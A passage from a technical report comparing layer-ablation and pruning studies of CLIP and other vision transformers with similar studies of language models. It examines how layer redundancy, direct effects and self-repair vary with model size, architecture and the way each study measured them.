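The models' output stages also differ. Swin and MaxViT average their final patch tokens, so a layer that writes only to patch tokens has a direct effect, as it would in SigLIP. Averaging could therefore spread direct effects over more layers even if redundancy were the same. DeiT and DINO use a class token and still decline gradually, so a gradual decline doesn't require averaging, though averaging may slow the decline in MaxViT.

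The same confounding affects another of their observations. To find images similar to a given one in a single respect, such as pattern, they needed about nine components in Swin and MaxViT and about three in the other models. They call Swin and MaxViT "larger models", but these two also differ from the others in architecture.

Studies that hold size fixed find large differences. ViT-Base and DeiT-Base share an architecture and tolerate very different numbers of removed blocks, as Viespoli and Nanni found, which also makes it hard to credit the robustness of DINOv2-Giant to its 40 blocks alone. Odonnat and colleagues compared four families of models at the same size, 307 million parameters. They measured how much accuracy a linear probe gains, on average over 18 datasets, if it uses the best place in the network instead of the final output:

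| Family, 307 million parameters | Gain from the best place (points) |
|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | 4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 |
| AIMv2, trained to generate images and text | 1.8 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 |

Across the 15 models Odonnat and colleagues tested, from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, size had no significant effect on this gain. The gain was smaller in models trained on more data, measured in image tokens seen. They warn that this is a correlation, since the model families also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality. None of the models is a CLIP, and the gain concerns what a probe can read from the network, not which layers produce the answer. Still, the result suggests checking how a small and a large model were trained before attributing a difference between them to size.

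### How to isolate the effect of size

A fair comparison uses models of several sizes, trained with the same recipe and ablated with the same protocol. Most of the CLIP models for this already exist, because Cherti and colleagues trained and released several sizes on datasets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs, for different lengths of time. A researcher can vary size while keeping the data and training length nearly fixed, then repeat the comparison on another dataset to see whether the pattern holds.

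The protocol could look like this:

1. Use the same text templates, the full ImageNet validation set and means from separate training images for every model.
2. Compute the cumulative direct-effect curves from both ends.
3. Skip each block in turn and let the later ones recompute. This costs $(L-1)/2$ ordinary passes per image, or 5.5 for 12 blocks and 15.5 for 32.
4. Also skip a quarter of the depth at a time. That is 3, 6 or 8 adjacent blocks in the three models, so each window is the same share of its network.
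5. Report margins as well as accuracy, and give accuracy as a share of the intact model's.
6. Plot every curve twice, once against the number of blocks from the end and once against the share of depth.

If the curves for models of different sizes overlap in the first plot, the stage has a fixed number of layers. If they overlap in the second, it has a fixed share of the layers. The curves may not overlap in either plot, or the direct effects may overlap in one and the total effects in the other.

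B/32 and B/16 are a useful control because they have the same depth and width but different patch sizes. Any difference between their curves indicates how much of the difference between B/16 and L/14 might come from patch size. Depth and width are harder to separate because both increase together in the standard CLIP sizes. Outside CLIP, the Swin family allows this separation, since Swin-Tiny and Swin-Small have the same width but different depths, and Swin-Small and Swin-Base have the same depth but different widths.

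Even the Swin training recipe isn't quite constant across sizes. It uses stochastic depth, which skips layers at random, at a rate that rises from 0.2 for Tiny to 0.3 for Small and 0.5 for Base. A model trained with layers missing will probably tolerate their removal afterwards, so the largest Swin might look the most redundant for that reason alone. A test of the effect of size would have to hold this rate fixed.

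The largest CLIP models would give the clearest answer about the final stage. OpenCLIP has a g/14 with 40 blocks and a bigG/14 with 48, both trained on LAION-2B, but nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer ablation of either. Starting from four layers in a 12-block model, the power law above predicts these lengths for the final stage:

| Blocks in the model | 12 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
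| Constant number ($\beta=0$) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow growth ($\beta=0.5$) | 4 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 8 |
| Constant share ($\beta=1$) | 4 | 8 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 16 |

The number of layers that matter for classification could stay constant or grow slowly with depth. At 24 blocks, these two possibilities differ by less than two layers, which is hard to see on a curve without a threshold. At 48 blocks, they differ by a factor of two. Perception Encoder has 50 layers, but its attention-pooling output lets patch tokens contribute directly to the image vector, so its curve would not be comparable with the others.

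## Comparing with language models

Language models use the same kind of transformer blocks as CLIP's image encoder, and researchers have run many more layer-removal experiments on them. Those experiments suggest what to expect from CLIP, but only when they measure the same thing as the CLIP experiments.

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model uses the final vector at every position to score each token in the vocabulary, while CLIP uses only the final vector of the class token.

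### Deleting and swapping blocks

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their "layer" is what this report calls a block. They skipped one block at a time, which is zero-ablation with later blocks recomputing. In a second experiment, they swapped two neighbouring blocks, so that block $l+1$ ran before block $l$. They compared the resulting next-token predictions on ordinary text with those of the intact model.

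The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. This range must leave out the worst cases, because deleting or swapping block 0 was catastrophic in every model and spread its predictions over much of the vocabulary. Swapping the last two blocks did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle of the network, both interventions did little harm, and swapping did less than deleting. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* had also found swapping less harmful than deleting in vision transformers.

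Lad and colleagues think of block 0 as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector. Without block 0, all later blocks receive vectors unlike those in training. The Tuned Lens paper's earlier result for the first layer fits this account.

Lad and colleagues' 72% to 95% is the rate of agreement with the intact model, which is a stricter standard than accuracy, as the transcoder results for CLIP showed. A CLIP model that lost 2 points of accuracy could therefore score well below 98% on this measure.

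### The four proposed stages

From the sensitive ends and the robust middle, and from several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early blocks join pieces of words into words and names. Attention heads there look mostly at the nearest earlier tokens, and attention becomes less local with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and it does not do this on tokens that form no word.
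2. **Feature engineering.** Blocks up to about the midpoint build features of meaning. A linear probe that tests whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences does best in the middle blocks. The logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions there.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, MLP neurons that raise the scores of a few specific tokens become common. Their density peaks at roughly 85% of the depth, and the lens's predictions approach the final ones over the same blocks. Probes on groups of these neurons predicted whether the next token ends in "-ing" better than probes on single neurons did.
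4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last blocks, neurons that lower specific scores outnumber those that raise them, and the MLP outputs grow larger. Running a group of late blocks twice made the model more certain of its predictions.

The deletion experiments alone support only three regions, because the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling falls inside the middle layers, which are robust to deletion. The evidence for that boundary comes from the probes, the lens and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may share a block, and that individual tokens may follow other paths.

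The last two stages don't transfer easily to CLIP, because the evidence for them concerns MLP neurons that directly affect next-token scores, and CLIP's MLP layers directly add little image-specific information to the output. The middle stage has a closer parallel. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that language models' intermediate states often work better for downstream tasks than their final ones. Probes of vision models, including CLIP, often show the same.

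### Late blocks that depend little on one another

A block can matter to the output directly, or because later blocks build on it. Csordás and colleagues separated the two in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-block model from Meta, and repeated the main analyses on other Llama models and on Alibaba's Qwen 3. They skipped block $s$, let the rest recompute, and measured for every later block $l$

$$D(s,l)=\frac{\lVert c_l-\bar c_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert},$$

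where $c_l$ is what block $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\bar c_l$ is what it adds after the skip. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, usually ten school maths problems.

Skipping a block in the first half of the network changed the later blocks a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the output about as much. The late blocks therefore seem to make separate contributions to the same prediction. When the researchers skipped blocks only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top.

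This experiment has a rough counterpart in CLIP, where the patch tokens correspond to the earlier tokens and the class token is the position that makes the prediction. In Llama, the earlier tokens have supplied nearly all their information by the middle of the network. In CLIP B/32, the MLP layers with the largest influence through later attention are in blocks 8 to 10 out of 12, so the patches still gain useful information close to the end. The Llama result is a maximum relative change and the CLIP result is a loss of accuracy, so they support only a broad comparison.

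Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of the 14-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more blocks. CLIP's final stage looks more like a fixed number of attention layers across model sizes. Both findings can be true because the linear maps use whole residual streams, while the CLIP result concerns only direct contributions.

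Neighbouring blocks in some language models also partly cancel each other's contributions. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what adjacent blocks add to the residual stream. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network, and most of the correction came from the MLP layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect. When the researchers doubled a block's contribution, the next block opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next block often added some of it back, especially early in the network.

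When a later block cancels part of what an earlier block wrote, ablation can make the earlier block look less useful than it is. Suppose block 5 adds 1.0 along some direction and block 6 subtracts 0.8. If block 6 stops subtracting once block 5 is gone, deleting block 5 lowers the total by only 0.2, even though block 6 normally acts on the full 1.0. Patrawala and colleagues cite a study of vision transformers that found positive similarities between layers instead. But the attention and MLP layers within one block of DINOv2-Giant can nearly cancel each other, so vision models can have this problem too.

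### Direct effects by layer type, and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's top token. They used the same language model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks, and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while very late layers had only direct effects. CLIP's early blocks probably follow the same pattern, judging by the losses when a linear map replaces one of them.

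In the language model, many late MLP layers lower the score of the top token, and they lower it less when an attention layer that raised it is ablated, so their direct effect depends on the input. In CLIP, by contrast, the MLP layers' direct effects are close to constant across images.

After ablations in its middle layers, McGrath and colleagues' language model restored about 70% of the lost score, because later attention layers compensated and later MLP layers stopped pushing the score down. Attention layers did more of the restoring after early ablations. After ablation at layer 23, nearly all of it came from the MLP layers. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. In CLIP B/32, the gap between the second-order and total ablations of block 9 suggests something similar.

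*ShortGPT* (2024) reports perplexity by layer type for the last block of Llama-2-7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Removed from the last block | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention layer | 7.65 |
| MLP layer | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Removing Llama 2's last attention layer has little effect on its performance, but removing its last MLP layer does serious damage. CLIP appears to show the opposite pattern. Its performance drops only slightly when its MLP terms are replaced with constants, but drops sharply when its last block is replaced with a linear map.

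The contrast may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. *ShortGPT* removed the whole MLP output, including its constant part, and perplexity rises when a model becomes badly calibrated even if its top prediction stays correct. Mean-ablating that MLP layer and measuring how often the top prediction is correct would give a figure closer to CLIP's.

### Redundant by which test?

"Redundant" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests of whether blocks $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable. The replacement test copies the weights of $j$ into block $i$, so $j$'s computation runs twice and $i$'s is lost. The interchange test swaps the two blocks' weights, so both computations still run, but in a different order. Both tests score a pair by how much the output probabilities change.

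Garcia then removed the blocks that each test marked as most redundant, along with blocks chosen at random and blocks chosen by how little they change their input. These are the rises in perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text:

| Blocks chosen by | Qwen3-8B, 1 removed | Qwen3-8B, 3 removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
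| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |
| Input–output similarity | 2.5% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 489.5% |
| Random | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, the replacement test did worse than random selection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two swap tests tied, and neither beat random selection when three blocks were removed. The Qwen figure of 10.2% comes from the better of two ways of applying the interchange test. The other gave 15.3%, still far below 48.1%.

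The similarity row is directly relevant to the vision results because Viespoli and Nanni ranked blocks by the same kind of score. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the blocks selected by similarity (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity almost sixfold. A poor result after removing "the least important blocks" may therefore reflect a poor ranking, so a CLIP study that removes several blocks should also remove randomly chosen blocks as a control.

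In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found the same kind of interaction between deletions as *TOAST* did in a ViT-L. Skipping blocks 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which add up to 17.0%, but skipping all three together raised it by 22.3%. The effect of removing layers also depends on the test. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) removed a run of similar blocks and then repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. According to Csordás and colleagues, removing half the layers this way had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but a larger effect on maths.

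### Attention layers or MLP layers

The closest match between research on language models and on vision transformers is a pruning method called LLM-Drop. He, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed it for language models in *What Matters in Transformers?*, and Viespoli and Nanni applied it to vision transformers with the same similarity score and no retraining. Two of the models have 40 blocks each: Llama-2-13B, which answered questions from eight benchmarks, and DINOv2-Giant, which classified ImageNet images.

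| Removed | Llama-2-13B, average score | DINOv2-Giant, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 86.5 |
| 8 blocks | 60.7 | 85.7 |
| MLP layers (8 in Llama, 10 in DINOv2) | 61.9 | about 77 |
| Attention layers (8 in Llama, 10 in DINOv2) | 68.1 | about 72 |
| 16 attention layers | 66.1 | |

Llama loses almost nothing with 8 attention layers removed and about 2 points with 16 removed, while DINOv2 loses 14 points with 10 removed. Whether removing whole blocks or single layers hurts more also differs between the models. Llama's losses are larger than they look, because guessing would score about 37.5 on the eight benchmarks. Counting only the score above guessing, Llama keeps about 76% of its performance without 8 blocks and 93% without 16 attention layers.

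Other language models also keep most of their performance when some attention layers are removed. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B keeps over 95% of its performance without 12 of its 32 attention layers, with the layers chosen by a different ranking. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), removing a third of the attention layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered average performance by less than 2%.

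Larger language models tolerate layer removal better than smaller ones, though. In He and colleagues' tests, dropping half the attention layers lowered Llama-3-70B's score from 75.1 to 73.3 and Llama-3-8B's from 67.6 to 55.4. *DeltaLLM* (2025) likewise found that removing layers hurt the small Phi 3.5 more than the 70-billion-parameter models. Results from large language models may therefore be a poor guide to how well a 12-block CLIP tolerates layer removal.

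In vision transformers, the kind of layer that looks redundant varies by model. Ranking layers by similarity removes attention layers first in DINOv2 and SwinV2, but MLP layers first in ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. In DeiT-Base, the joint ranking removes 11 of the 12 MLP layers before any attention layer. The ranking also predicts accuracy loss poorly. DINOv2's attention layers look more redundant than its MLP layers, yet removing ten attention layers lowers accuracy more than removing ten MLP layers.

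*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the language-model work, attributes the redundancy of attention to three things: attention weights concentrated on few tokens, token vectors that have become too alike, and attention outputs that are small compared with the stream. This redundancy appears even in models with random weights, so part of the low score must come from the architecture rather than from training.

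### Which results can stand side by side

The table compares the main results. Only the first two rows come from the same procedure, and even those two are for different tasks.

| Quantity measured | Language models | Vision transformers | Do the protocols match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after dropping the blocks that change their input least | Llama-2-13B, 8 of 40: 68.2 to 60.7 | DINOv2-Giant, 8 of 40: 86.5% to 85.7% | Yes, apart from the tasks |
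| Score after dropping the attention layers that change their input least | Llama-2-13B, 16 of 40: 68.2 to 66.1 | DINOv2-Giant, 10 of 40: 86.5% to about 72% | Yes, apart from the tasks and the number dropped |
| Effect of skipping one block | GPT-2 and Pythia: 72–95% of top predictions unchanged, block 0 critical | ViT-Base: accuracy 80.3% to 73.2% without its lowest-ranked block; no figure for CLIP | Partly: same deletion, different score and choice of block |
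| Similarity of what neighbouring blocks add | About −0.2 in five of seven families | Positive in one study of vision transformers | Apparently |
| Direct effect of single layers | 7B model: late MLP layers push against the top token, depending on the input | CLIP: MLP terms close to constant | No: score of one token against accuracy |
| Accuracy as direct terms become constants, from the first block on | None of these studies measured it | CLIP L/14: almost flat until the last four attention layers | No counterpart |
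| Recovery after ablation | 7B model: about 70% of the lost score in middle layers | CLIP B/32, block 9: 52.3% accuracy with recomputation, 29.6% for second-order effects alone | No: different ablations and measures |

CLIP's direct-effect curve is easy to confuse with the deletion results of Lad and colleagues because both have a long stretch where removal has little effect. The flat stretch in CLIP's curve covers only direct effects, with up to 20 attention layers' terms replaced at once. Lad and colleagues removed a single block and let everything after it change, so only their result shows that a network still works after losing any one middle block.

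Removing many blocks gives a very different picture. Llama-2-70B fell from 73.9 to 54.4 when He and colleagues dropped 16 of its 80 blocks.

Two experiments would make the comparison fair. One is the missing CLIP experiment, which would skip one block at a time and count the images whose predicted class stays the same. The other would replace a language model's direct attention terms with their means, from the first block on, at the position that makes the prediction. If the language model's curve fell steadily from the middle while CLIP's stayed flat until the last four layers, the concentration in CLIP would be a real difference between the two kinds of model.

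### Why the two kinds of model might differ

The explanations in this part are reasoning from the architectures, and none of the studies above tests them.

CLIP's class token starts with no information about the image and gets all of it through attention. A token in a language model starts as the vector of its own word, so the model can often guess the next word even without much attention, such as "York" after "New". A model that relies on a class token should therefore be more sensitive to losing the attention layers that bring image information into it. ViT-Base and DeiT-Base fit this, since their MLP layers rank as more redundant than their attention layers. SwinV2 also fits, since it has no class token and keeps 96.2% of its accuracy without 8 attention layers.

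DeiT and DINO also have class tokens that start with no information about the image, but their direct effects are spread over more layers, so this starting point can't explain why CLIP's direct effects are concentrated so late.

CLIP also produces its output from a single vector, and zero-shot classification only requires ranking the class names for that vector. A language model must give good probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and late MLP layers can improve these probabilities without new information from other tokens. This would fit both the MLP-heavy final layers of Llama 2 and the late blocks that Csordás and colleagues describe as refining the prediction. CLIP's last MLP layers have less of this work to do.

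LLM-Drop's similarity score averages over all tokens, which is reasonable for a language model because every position produces an output. CLIP classifies images from a single token, and averaging nearly hides it, so anyone applying LLM-Drop to CLIP should score this class token separately.

Stochastic depth could also explain some of the difference. According to *Don't Drop Dropout*, it makes both language and vision transformers more robust to losing layers, but developers of large language models have mostly stopped using it. A vision model trained with it could therefore tolerate layer removal better than a language model trained without it.
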